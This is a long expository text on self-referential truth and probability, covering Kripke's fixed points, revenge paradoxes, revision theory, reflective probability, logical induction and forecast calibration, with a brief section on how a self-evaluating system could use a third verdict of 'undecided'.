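| This sentence is true or not true. | undecided | true in some, false in none |
| This sentence is false. | undecided | undecided in all |

The third sentence in the table also belongs to the class Kripke calls intrinsic, because it can get a value without an arbitrary choice. "The truth-teller is true or not true" is never false either, but it is not intrinsic, because under the Kleene rules it becomes true only after someone picks a value for the truth-teller. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, proves that the values a sentence takes in some or all fixed points determine whether it is grounded or paradoxical, but not whether it is intrinsic.

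A sentence that is undecided at the least fixed point can therefore still have an answer. Bae's circular puzzle, relabelled here, consists of P ("Q is true"), Q ("R is false") and R ("P is false and Q is true"). The rounds leave all three undecided, because the truth of each statement depends on another. Yet the puzzle's one solution, with P and Q true and R false, is also a fixed point.

### What the language cannot express

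Calling the liar sentence L ("L is not true") neither true nor false seemed to bring the contradiction back. Kripke's language avoids the contradiction because "L is not true" is itself undecided there. Anyone who follows the construction can see that L is not true, but no true sentence of the language expresses this. Such a sentence would be L itself, and L would then be true.

Saying "L is neither true nor false" does not help either, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that in this logic it is equivalent to "L is both true and false". L is defined as "L is not true", and the theory makes "L is true" interchangeable with L, so L is interchangeable with its own negation.

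If the language gains the missing word "undecided", true of exactly the sentences without a value, a new liar paradox arises. Consider "This sentence is false or undecided." If it is true, it is false or undecided. If it is false or undecided, it is true, because that is what it states. The new word also breaks the argument that the process stops. "B is undecided" would be true at the start and false after round one, so the process would have to retract a value it had already assigned.

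Philosophers call this pattern revenge, because the notion used to deal with one liar sentence can be used to construct another. Some theories describe L as "not determinately true", but they then have to deal with the new liar "This sentence is not determinately true." Hartry Field's theory has infinitely many "determinately" operators of increasing strength, each of which can describe liars that the weaker ones cannot.

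Kripke also considered returning to classical logic after the process ends. This step, which he calls closing off, makes "is true" false of every sentence that the rounds did not make true. L is the sentence "L is not true", so it now holds even though the predicate "true" does not apply to it. The truth schema holds only for sentences that had a value before the closing off.

A short argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Reinhardt and Bacon, shows that this oddity is unavoidable in classical logic. Suppose a theory labels some sentences "safe" and includes the truth schema for all of them. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "if D is safe, then D is not true".

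1. Suppose D is safe. Then D is true if and only if D holds.
2. If D holds, then D is not true, so by step 1 it does not hold.
3. If D does not hold, then D is safe and true, so by step 1 it does hold.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so D is not safe.
5. But if D is not safe, "if D is safe, then D is not true" holds automatically, and that is D.

The theory proves D and also proves that D is not safe. So no consistent theory of this kind can adopt the rule that whatever it proves is safe. Like Tarski's theorem, this is a formal limit that applies whatever label is chosen.

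### Replies that accept a hierarchy

Kripke doubted that a universal language was possible and conceded that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained. In his view, the least fixed point describes a language before its speakers reflect on how "true" came to apply as it does. Speakers can say that the liar sentence is not true only at a later stage, in a richer language. He accepted that terms such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" belong only to that richer language, because they are philosophers' terms and not part of everyday speech.

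Contextualists treat revenge as the main problem. Two steps in reasoning about the liar seem sound: the first concludes that the sentence is not true because it is defective, and the second concludes that what it states is therefore correct after all. Tyler Burge explains this by letting the context set the level of "true", somewhat as it sets the place meant by "here". The liar is not true at the level where someone first uses it, but it is true at the wider level from which they later assess it. Charles Parsons and Michael Glanzberg take a true sentence to be one that expresses a true proposition, and they locate the change in the range of available propositions, which grows as the reasoning proceeds.

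These theories improve on Tarski's because, with Kripke's method, "true" at each level can apply to much of that level's own language. But they must rule out phrases such as "true at some level" or "true in any context", which would bring the paradox back. Glanzberg accepts that, as a result, nobody can ever generalise over absolutely everything. That is a large claim to accept in order to handle one family of sentences, but the other options also have serious drawbacks. Graham Priest, for example, holds that the liar sentence is both true and false, and gives up the rule that a contradiction implies everything. He can state the liar's status in his own language, but critics argue that he then has trouble stating that an ordinary sentence is only true.

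### Supervaluation

The Kleene rules leave "C is true or C is not true" undecided, although it looks like a truth of logic. Supervaluation, a method due to Bas van Fraassen, avoids this by counting a sentence as true if it comes out true under every way of filling all the gaps in "true" with definite answers.

For A, B and C the results match Kripke's. In round one B is true under every filling because 2 + 2 = 4, while A and C are true under some fillings and false under others. In round two only fillings that count B as true remain, so A becomes true. C still varies across fillings and never gets a value. The result differs from Kripke's for "C is true or C is not true", which is true in round one, as is every other theorem of classical logic. The drawback is that an "or" sentence can be true when neither of its parts is. The revenge problem also remains, since the liar still has no value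 and the language still cannot truly state that the liar is not true.

The Kleene rules also handle conditionals poorly. For a liar sentence L, even "if L, then L" is undecided, so not every instance of the truth schema is true. In *Adequate conditionals and Kripke’s theory of truth*, Stern (2024) adds a conditional for which "if P, then Q" holds whenever Q follows from P. This requires a new form of supervaluation.

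### Gupta and Belnap's revision theory

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap keep classical logic and do without gaps. Their theory, which Hans Herzberger also developed independently in an early form, starts with a guess that marks every sentence true or false. It then uses the truth schema to replace the guess with a new one, again and again. If the first guess marks A, B and C all false, the sequence runs as follows:

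| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | false | false | false |
| Round 1 | false | true | true |
| Round 2 | true | true | false |
| Round 3 | true | true | true |
| Round 4 | true | true | false |

Whatever the first guess, B is true from round one and A from round two, while C alternates between true and false forever. The theory calls A and B stably true and C unstable. It accepts the alternation as an accurate picture of how people reason about the liar. On this view, "true" has a circular definition, and its meaning is a rule for revising guesses about which sentences it applies to.

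The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives a case where revision does better than the Kleene rules. Let X be "Y is true or Z is true", Y be "X is true", and Z be "X is not true". Informally, X is either true or not true, so one of Y and Z is true, and hence X is true. Revision reaches the same result from any initial guess. By round three, X and Y are true and Z is false, and these values no longer change. The least fixed point under the Kleene rules leaves all three undecided. The strictest version of supervaluation also settles them, because it admits only fillings that count exactly one of each sentence and its negation as true, and Z is the negation of Y.

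But revision does not reliably find a solution when one exists. In Bae's puzzle, the guess that P, Q and R are all false leads to these values for P, Q and R:

false, true, false  
true, true, true  
true, false, false  
false, true, false

and the same three lines then repeat for ever. Seven of the eight possible guesses end in this loop. Only a first guess that is already the solution stays put.

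Under revision, later rounds are also not guaranteed to keep the results of earlier ones. In *Revision without revision sequences*, Rivello tries to recover this guarantee by bringing Gupta and Belnap's ideas into Kripke's framework, where each stage improves on the last.

### Weaver's case for intuitionistic logic

In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) argues for a different change of logic, to intuitionistic logic, in which proving "S or not S" requires proving one of the two, and "not not S" does not imply S. He assumes, in order to derive a contradiction, that some function gives every meaningful sentence a definite value, true or false. The sentence "this function gives this sentence the value false" is then surely meaningful, because it only reports a value of the function, but either value leads to a contradiction. He concludes that some meaningful sentences have no definite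 value and that reasoning about truth must therefore be intuitionistic. The argument supports the first conclusion better than the second, since Kripke also denies that every sentence has a value but uses a different logic.

Switching to intuitionistic logic is not enough by itself either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the liar argument that never uses "S or not S". Assuming that L is true leads to a contradiction, so L is not true, which is what L states. Intuitionists accept each step. Weaver therefore applies the truth schema only to meaningful sentences, and adds a predicate "assertible" for what reason compels us to affirm. He accepts that a meaningful sentence is assertible if it holds. He rejects the converse, that a sentence holds if it is assertible, even for 0 = 1, because nobody has an outside guarantee that the axioms we feel compelled to accept will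 remain consistent. Löb's theorem restricts the corresponding step from "provable" to "true".

This restriction blocks the paradox. If the liar were meaningless, it would by definition be not true, and what it states would then be meaningful. So it is not meaningless. If it were meaningful, the truth schema would apply and 0 = 1 would be assertible. But "0 = 1 is assertible" does not imply 0 = 1, so this does not refute the claim that the liar is meaningful. Weaver calls that claim "anomalous" and holds that asking whether the liar is true makes no sense until the claim is settled.

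He has proved that the system is consistent. Peano arithmetic with an assertibility predicate of this kind even proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, and it gives only weak assurance of consistency, because an assertible sentence in this system may still be false.

The three sentences show another drawback of Weaver's approach, on which a compound sentence is meaningful only if all its parts are. B contains "C is true", so if C is read as the liar, "C is not true", B cannot be asserted unless the liar is meaningful. The same goes for A, which states that B is true, and for any other sentence that mentions the liar's truth. Under Kripke's rules, B is still true because 2 + 2 = 4.

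### How hard the fixed points are to compute

For arithmetic, no program can compute the least fixed point, because it includes the truth value of every ordinary arithmetical sentence, and no program can compute those. Even a machine that could look up the truth value of any arithmetical sentence could not compute the fixed point. If it could, it could also compute truth for the next language in Tarski's hierarchy, which has a truth predicate for arithmetic, because Kripke showed that all the finite levels of the hierarchy can be defined within the fixed point. That language could then define its own truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. The rounds continue up to the first infinite ordinal that no program can describe. The stable truths of revision theory are even harder to compute.

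For a finite set of n sentences, however, the Kleene rules need at most n rounds of n evaluations each, once the facts are known. A direct application of supervaluation may have to check 2ⁿ ways of assigning true or false to the undecided sentences in a single round, and revision has 2ⁿ possible first guesses. The Kleene rules therefore need the least computation of the three methods, but they also leave the most sentences undecided.

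### What a self-evaluator could borrow

A system that judges a set of statements, including statements about its own verdicts, could use this order of evaluation. It would first judge the statements that do not mention verdicts, then use those results to judge the statements that do, and continue until a round changes nothing. It would need a third verdict, "undecided", for any statements left over. For A, B and C it would return "correct", "correct" and "undecided". If it had only "correct" and "incorrect", it would have to give C a verdict that contradicts itself.

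The same rules can handle missing facts. If a model lacks the information to decide a factual statement, it can mark the statement undecided and still accept an "or" statement whose other part it has marked true. If it gets the information later, it doesn't have to withdraw any earlier verdicts. The rules don't protect against factual errors, however. If a model wrongly marks "James Monroe was the third president" true in the first round, the error carries over into later rounds.

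Revenge shows why "undecided" must also stay separate from "incorrect". Consider the sentence "Your first verdict on this sentence will be 'incorrect' or 'undecided'." If the system replies "correct", the sentence is false and the verdict is wrong. Either of the other replies makes the sentence true, so "incorrect" is also wrong, while "undecided" is not an error but leaves a true sentence unjudged. A second pass can judge it correctly, as with the earlier sentence about a first verdict of "incorrect". This is a modest form of the hierarchy, in which each pass judges statements about the passes before it.

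For a small set of sentences, a program could also find out why a sentence is undecided by checking every way of assigning them true or false. The liar has no consistent assignment, the truth-teller has two, and Bae's puzzle has one, which the program could report as the answer.

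## Probability in place of truth

A system that judges its own statements can assign each one a probability instead of labeling it correct, incorrect or undecided.

Using probabilities doesn't by itself avoid Tarski's theorem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines assignments that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and reserve intermediate values for uncertain claims about the physical world. No formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, because "has probability 1" would then define the set of true arithmetic sentences, which Tarski proved impossible. The natural alternative requires probability 1 only for the sentences that a theory such as PA proves. Arithmetic can define some assignments of this weaker kind, but the paper shows that they are not computable.

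### The exact principle and its refutation

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to build a language that can state the probabilities of its own sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work, published an excerpt in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. The excerpt includes the objection that constructions like Kripke's leave many interesting sentences undefined, along with the liar sentence.

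The construction starts from a theory T, such as PA, and an assignment P that gives each sentence a probability. P must be coherent, which means that the models of T can be given weights totaling 1 so that the probability of each sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Contradictions therefore get 0 and theorems of T get 1. The language also contains a new symbol, Prob, which is meant to stand for P, but coherence doesn't guarantee that it does. For example, a coherent P could give a sentence probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the statement that Prob of that sentence is 0.

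The obvious remedy is to require, for every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(S) < b if and only if P(a < Prob(S) < b) = 1.

No probability assignment satisfies this. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that holds if and only if Prob(G) < 1.

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1. By the principle, "Prob(G) < 1" has probability 1. That statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
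2. Suppose P(G) is 1. Then the equivalent statement "Prob(G) < 1" also has probability 1. By the principle, read from right to left, P(G) is below 1, again a contradiction.

Only the second step reads the principle from right to left. Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept the other direction:

If a < P(S) < b, then P(a < Prob(S) < b) = 1.

This is the outer reflection principle, so called because it describes P from outside, in the metalanguage. Only a weak form of the converse holds. If P gives any positive probability to "Prob(S) is between a and b, endpoints included", then P(S) is in that range. The language can therefore describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

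Let H be the sentence "my probability is below 60%". If P(H) were below 0.6, the outer principle would give probability 1 to "Prob(H) < 0.6", which is H, so P(H) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(H) were above 0.6, the principle would give probability 1 to "Prob(H) > 0.6", so P(H) would be 0, also a contradiction. So P(H) is exactly 0.6. By the same argument, the sentence "my probability is below p" has probability p for any p above 0 and up to 1.

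P gives probability 1 to the statement that Prob(H) lies between 0.599 and 0.601, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.6. But it gives only 60% to "Prob(H) is below 0.6", because that statement is equivalent to H, and the remaining 40% to "Prob(H) is 0.6 or more".

Someone outside the system can tell that H is false as a statement about P, because P(H) is exactly 0.6. The case of G, "my probability is below 1", is more awkward because P assigns it probability 1, which makes it false of P too. The system's error about its own probability is smaller than any positive fraction, but it still gives a false sentence full probability.

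### Why a suitable assignment exists

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the existence proof, which relies on a fixed point. For any coherent assignment Q, f(Q) is the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < Prob(S) < b" that is correct about Q. The members of f(Q) describe Q correctly, though they may differ from Q. A fixed point is an assignment that belongs to its own set, so it describes itself correctly and satisfies the outer principle.

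Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection, provided the space of assignments has a suitable shape (compact and convex, which it does) and the collections meet three conditions:

- No collection is empty. Take a model of T, interpret Prob as Q, and give probability 1 to every sentence true in that model.
- The average of two members is also a member. If two assignments both give a statement probability 1, so does their average.
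- Limits preserve membership. Suppose Q₁, Q₂ and so on approach Q, and members of their collections approach Q′. Then Q′ must belong to f(Q).

The list uses intervals because of the third condition. If Q(S) is strictly between a and b, then all sufficiently late members of the sequence also give S a value strictly between a and b. Their partners all give probability 1 to "a < Prob(S) < b", so Q′ does too. An exact statement such as "Prob(S) = 0.6" would break this argument, because a sequence of numbers can approach 0.6 without reaching it.

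One can see the fixed point directly for H alone. If Q gives H a probability below 0.6, every member of f(Q) gives H probability 1. If Q gives H more than 0.6, every member gives it 0. If Q gives H exactly 0.6, the list doesn't determine whether Prob(H) is slightly below 0.6, so members of f(Q) can give H any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.6.

Kripke's rounds build their fixed point step by step, whereas Kakutani's theorem provides no method for finding one. No program could compute the whole assignment anyway. A program that computed even rough values for every sentence could separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

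### Inner reflection

The outer principle is a fact about P. A system that reasoned about its own reliability would need a corresponding sentence in its own language:

For all S, a and b: if a < Prob(S) < b, then Prob(a < Prob(S) < b) = 1.

This is the inner reflection principle. The 2013 paper showed that P cannot give probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflective consistency. A later proof shows that the combination of inner reflection and coherence cannot have positive probability. Let R be the sentence "Prob is coherent, gives probability 1 to T's theorems, and satisfies the inner reflection principle", and let G again be "my probability is below 1".

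1. By the outer principle, P(G) = 1. Any lower value would give probability 1 to "Prob(G) < 1", which is G.
2. Now reason inside T and assume R. Suppose Prob(G) < 1. By inner reflection, Prob gives 1 to the statement "Prob(G) < 1". T proves that this statement is equivalent to G, and Prob is coherent, so Prob(G) = 1. The supposition was wrong, so Prob(G) is 1 and G is false.
3. T therefore proves "if R, then not G". Since P is coherent, P(R) is at most P(not G).
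4. By step 1, P(not G) is 0. So P(R) is 0.

The difference between "less than 1" and "0" matters because conditioning on evidence could raise R's probability from one in a million but not from 0.

P does better on individual cases. For any sentence S, numbers a and b, and small positive allowance e, it gives probability 1 to the weaker statement that if a < Prob(S) < b, then Prob gives more than 1 − e to "a − e < Prob(S) < b + e". Similarly, PA proves every instance of Artemov's consistency scheme but not the generalisation.

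The Alignment Forum post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses the same sentence G to show a further drawback, that P puts all its weight on nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Since P(G) is 1, the outer principle gives probability 1 to "Prob(G) > 0.9", to "Prob(G) > 0.99", and so on. P is countably additive, so it also gives probability 1 to the whole infinite list. But G, which also has probability 1, states that Prob(G) is below 1. No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so only nonstandard models can satisfy all these statements. The post constructs an alternative that uses only standard models and still satisfies a version of the outer principle. This alternative is only finitely additive, so it can give probability 1 to every item on an infinite list but 0 to the list as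 a whole.

A related approach with a similar defect bases a theory of truth on Łukasiewicz logic, which uses the real numbers from 0 to 1 as degrees of truth, so the liar can be exactly half true. Hartry Field called this theory the most successful he had considered until then, but rejected it because Greg Restall had shown that it is omega-inconsistent when it includes quantifiers. Like PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", it implies that some number has a certain property, but also that 0 lacks it, 1 lacks it, and so on for every ordinary number. *Infinitesimally False* argues that Field rejected the theory too soon.

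### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily. Unlike the 2013 assignment, it is computable. Standard probability theory gives every theorem probability 1, whether or not anyone has found a proof, but a reasoner with limited time needs to be able to say that a distant digit of π has a 10% chance of being 7.

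The algorithm's probabilities work like market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the algorithm gives the sentence 60% on some day, anyone can buy or sell shares at 60 cents that day. A theorem prover gradually releases proved sentences. A trader is a strategy for responding to prices, and it exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false to sentences that the theorems released so far have not excluded. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. A trader is efficient if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

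This requirement has many consequences, because a trader can profit from any persistent error in the prices that an efficient program can detect. If an efficient program generates a series of theorems and the market keeps pricing them at 80 cents, a trader can buy each one and wait for its proof. The prices of these theorems therefore approach $1, possibly long before the proofs arrive.

To set each day's prices, the algorithm simulates a growing pool of traders with limited budgets and searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the counterpart of Kakutani's for ordinary functions. The theorem requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit a liar sentence such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 60 cents". It would buy at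 every price below 60 cents, sell at every price from 60 cents up, and always gain at least 40 cents a share. A trader whose orders change continuously can't do this, because if it buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

For a sequence of these sentences, one for each day, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 60 cents, and to p in general. Traders would buy if the price stayed noticeably lower and sell if it stayed noticeably higher. Eventually it is so close to 60 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Each sentence is still either true or false, and once its day is over, anyone with enough computing power can find out which by calculating the price precisely, just as a second pass can judge a sentence about the first verdict.

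The introspection theorem describes the probabilities that the algorithm assigns to claims about its own current probabilities. It applies to any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can generate, and to the claim, for each sentence, that "today's probability for this sentence is between a and b". The algorithm gives this claim a probability close to 1 when the sentence's probability is inside the range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 when it is outside by more than that margin. Both the margin and the remaining error shrink to zero over time. The theorem guarantees nothing when the sentence's probability is close to an endpoint, as it is for liar sentences.

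The algorithm also comes to assign probabilities near 1 to the statement that PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. Its probability for full consistency, Con(PA), stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the limit, because PA neither proves nor refutes that sentence.

### Trust in later probabilities

Löb's theorem restricts the step from "I prove S" to "S". A probabilistic counterpart of that step would be:

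P_now(S, given that P_later(S) is above p) is at least p.

A reasoner's current probability for a statement can equal the expected value of its later probability even if the reasoner has no trust in its later judgement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner that assigns S a probability of 50% now and expects to assign it 0% later if S is true and 100% if S is false. The expected value is 50%, which matches the current probability, but the reasoner expects its later judgement to be wrong in both cases.

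The counterpart as written is too strong, though. Let S be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". Given that the later probability is above 50%, S is certainly false, so its probability now should be 0. The present reasoner can judge S more accurately than the later one because it is given the exact later probability.

The self-trust theorem therefore replaces the strict condition that the later probability exceeds p with a weight that rises continuously from 0 at p to 1 slightly above p. With this change, a logical inductor satisfies the inequality, up to an error that vanishes over time. The theorem also assumes that an efficient program can generate the sentences and that the algorithm can calculate the later day in reasonable time (polynomial in that day's number).

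This is the closest any of these systems comes to the trust that an agent needs in its successor, but it still falls well short. The guarantee applies to a long sequence of sentences and doesn't establish whether a particular judgement on a particular day deserves trust. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor, and that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions.

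### Reflective oracles

Logical induction handles liar sentences through prices that converge, while *Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses randomness. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. This one answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

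An oracle that may answer randomly when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the question can handle a program designed to contradict it. Suppose a program M queries the oracle about whether M's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 60%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, M never outputs 1, and if it always answers no, M always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes 40% of the time, M outputs 1 exactly 60% of the time, so a random answer is allowed.

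In return, a single answer is less informative, since a "yes" may mean only that the probability equals the threshold. The oracle also answers questions only about the outputs of programs, whereas the 2013 assignment covers every sentence of arithmetic.

A 2025 version is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the oracle's behaviour. There is no general way to tell how close the current guess is, so someone who needs an answer by a deadline has no guarantee of its accuracy.

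### Campbell-Moore's ranges of probability

Philosophers have mostly approached the problem from theories of truth and rational belief. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) extends Kripke's construction to a set of possible worlds with probabilities attached. A sentence can be true in some worlds, false in others and undecided in the rest. Its probability is at least the total probability of the worlds where it is true, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those where it is false.

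For example, let D be the sentence "The coin landed heads, or D has a probability below 60%", where the coin is fair. In the worlds with heads, D becomes true in the first round, because an "or" sentence is true when either part is true. These worlds have half the weight, so D has a probability of at least 50%. In the worlds with tails, D depends on whether its probability is below 60%, and the rounds never settle this. D therefore has a probability range of 50% to 100%. The outer reflection principle would instead require exactly 60%.

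Campbell-Moore's approach assigns ranges instead of single numbers, and a pure liar sentence gets the uninformative range of 0% to 100%. The approach also requires care in stating the principle that a reasoner knows its own probabilities. The simple version is that if S has a probability of at least r, then the claim "S has a probability of at least r" has probability 1. Following Stern's earlier work on necessity, Campbell-Moore uses a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name, so that the principle concerns what is true about the reasoner's probabilities.

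### Caie's case for incoherence

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a rational person may have to break the laws of probability. Consider "My credence in this sentence is below 50%", where credence means the probability a person gives to a claim. Suppose someone gives the sentence credence x and its negation credence y, and wants the lowest total Brier penalty on the two. Coherence requires y = 1 − x. The best coherent choice is x = 0.5, which makes the sentence false:

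(0.5 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 0.5

Keeping x at 0.5 but raising y to 1 gives:

(0.5 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.25

The second choice is more accurate, although the two credences add up to 150%. In a similar argument about bets, anyone who knows the person's credence can bet against it and always win. The continuity requirement in a logical inductor's market excludes a similar trader.

Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that applying the accuracy standard this way has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, it can reward doubting simple arithmetic. Let E be "My credence in E is below 50%, or my credence in 2 + 2 = 4 is at most 90%." For someone certain that 2 + 2 = 4, E is a liar sentence and carries a penalty of at least 0.25. Someone who lowers that credence to 90% makes E true, can give it credence 1, and gets a total penalty of only 0.01. Few people would conclude that this doubt is rational.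 The example suggests that Caie's standard rewards people for changing the facts to suit their credences, when an accuracy standard should reward the reverse.

### Axioms and van Fraassen's principle

One can also write down axioms for probabilities that apply to sentences about themselves, without first choosing a model. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proposes a basic theory called RKf for this purpose. "Type-free" means that a single probability predicate applies to all sentences, including those that contain it, with no hierarchy like Tarski's. The paper then uses RKf as a background for examining more contentious principles, including one from Bas van Fraassen:

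P_today(S, given that P_later(S) is exactly a) = a, whenever P_today gives "P_later(S) is exactly a" a probability above 0.

The paper also considers the version in which "later" is today, which makes the principle fully self-referential.

Liar sentences severely restrict both versions. Let S be "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is exactly 30%, S is true, so its probability given that fact is 1, not the 0.3 that the principle requires. If the later probability is exactly 70%, S is false, so its probability is 0 instead of 0.7. Every other value fails in the same way. The principle can therefore hold for S only if today's assignment gives probability 0 to every exact value of the later probability. A system that always states its confidence as a whole percentage, and is certain that it will, can't meet this condition, because the probabilities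 of the 101 possible values must add up to 1.

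## Calibration when the outcome depends on the forecast

Reflection principles constrain the probability of each sentence. Calibration is a weaker requirement because it concerns only frequencies over many forecasts. If a forecaster states the chance of rain every day, a mistake on one day can offset the opposite mistake on another. To measure calibration error, researchers group the days with the same forecast, take the distance between the forecast and the frequency of rain in each group, and average these distances over all the days. Even this weaker requirement can be impossible to meet if the outcomes depend on the forecasts.

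### Oakes and Dawid's diagonal argument

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that forecasters who obey the laws of probability and learn from each day's weather must be certain of their own long-run calibration. He doubted that any of them could be calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in a single page. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and, whenever the forecast is x, makes the chance of rain f(x), where

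f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2  
f(x) = 1 − x if x is above 1/2.

Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast, and let f(x) be the chance of rain when the forecast is x. If no x satisfies f(x) = x, then no forecast is calibrated. For example, it might rain on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30% and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%.

In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot gives a simpler version in which the opponent makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. Sorting the days into just two groups, by whether the forecast was below 50%, exposes the failure, since it snows on every day in the first group and on none in the second.

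The opponent doesn't need to watch the forecaster if the rule is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same forecast. The opponent can calculate the first forecast, choose the first day's weather, calculate the second forecast, and so on, and write down the whole sequence in advance. So every deterministic rule is miscalibrated on some fixed sequence of events. More data or computing power does not remove this formal limit.

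Belot argues that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns extending a record of snowy and dry days, each adding as many days as they like, the second player can always ruin the calibration of the finished record by opposing the forecasts for long enough on every turn. Belot concludes that Bayesian forecasters are certain they will be well calibrated but typically fail to be. But "typical" in this sense does not mean probable, and there is no reason to expect real weather to go against the forecast.

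### Foster and Vohra's randomising forecaster

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against any opponent. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must fix each day's outcome before seeing that day's random draw.

A single day shows why the timing matters. Suppose there have been 10 more rainy days than forecast among the 49% days, and 10 fewer than forecast among the 51% days, which makes a total error of 20. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between 49% and 51%. The new total is:

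| | Report 49% | Report 51% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20.51 | 19.51 | 20.01 |
| No rain | 19.51 | 20.51 | 20.01 |

The opponent chooses the weather without seeing the coin flip that determines the forecast, so the total grows by only 0.01 on average, whether or not it rains. An opponent who saw the coin first could add 0.51 every day. The forecaster can usually find a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts because it can't rain less often than a 0% forecast predicts or more often than a 100% forecast predicts, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between.

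*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives the general proof, which is less direct, as a game between a forecaster and an opponent with finitely many days and finitely many permitted forecasts. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomisation in it, could reply well by reporting each day's true chance of rain, rounded to the nearest permitted value. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in such a finite game, if one player has a good enough reply to each randomised strategy of the other, that player also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them. The forecaster can therefore use that strategy without knowing anything about the opponent. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

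With N permitted forecasts, Hart's proof guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days, which is 10% after 1,000 days and 1% after a million. Rounding accounts for up to half of the error. The rest comes from chance, since each forecast needs about N² days before the frequency of rain settles to within roughly 1/(2N). The bound on total error over T days grows in proportion to T^(2/3), and nobody improved on that exponent for more than two decades. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowers the exponent to about 0.663.

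Random sampling of tokens doesn't give a language model this guarantee. The forecaster has to choose the odds of each draw based on its past errors, which requires a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes.

### When the event depends on the number actually reported

If the event happens exactly when the reported probability is below 0.5, randomising the report no longer helps, because the event depends on the probability actually drawn.

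| Report | Event | Distance | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | happens | 0.80 | 0.6400 |
| 0.49 | happens | 0.51 | 0.2601 |
| 0.50 | does not happen | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.51 | does not happen | 0.51 | 0.2601 |
| 0.90 | does not happen | 0.90 | 0.8100 |

If an event happens exactly when a model reports a probability below 0.5 for it, every report misses the outcome by at least 0.5, so the Brier loss is never below 0.25. This event is an observable version of the liar-like sentence "The model gives this sentence a probability below 0.5."

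A forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 does no better on any single day. But the event then happens every other day, so when the two reports are pooled, the average forecast and the event's frequency are both 0.5. Always reporting 0.5 gives the lowest possible Brier loss, but the event then never happens, so pooling the days leaves an error of 0.5.

Foster and Hart (2018) define this pooling precisely in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*. For each report, they compare a weighted average of the reports with a weighted frequency of the event, giving more weight to days with closer reports. Suppose the weight falls linearly from 1 for an identical report to 0 for a report 0.1 away. For a report of 0.49, the 0.49 days have weight 1 and the 0.51 days have weight 0.8. The weighted frequency is 1/1.8, or about 0.556, and the weighted average report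 is about 0.499, so the error is about 0.057. If the forecaster alternates between 0.4999 and 0.5001, the error falls to about 0.0005.

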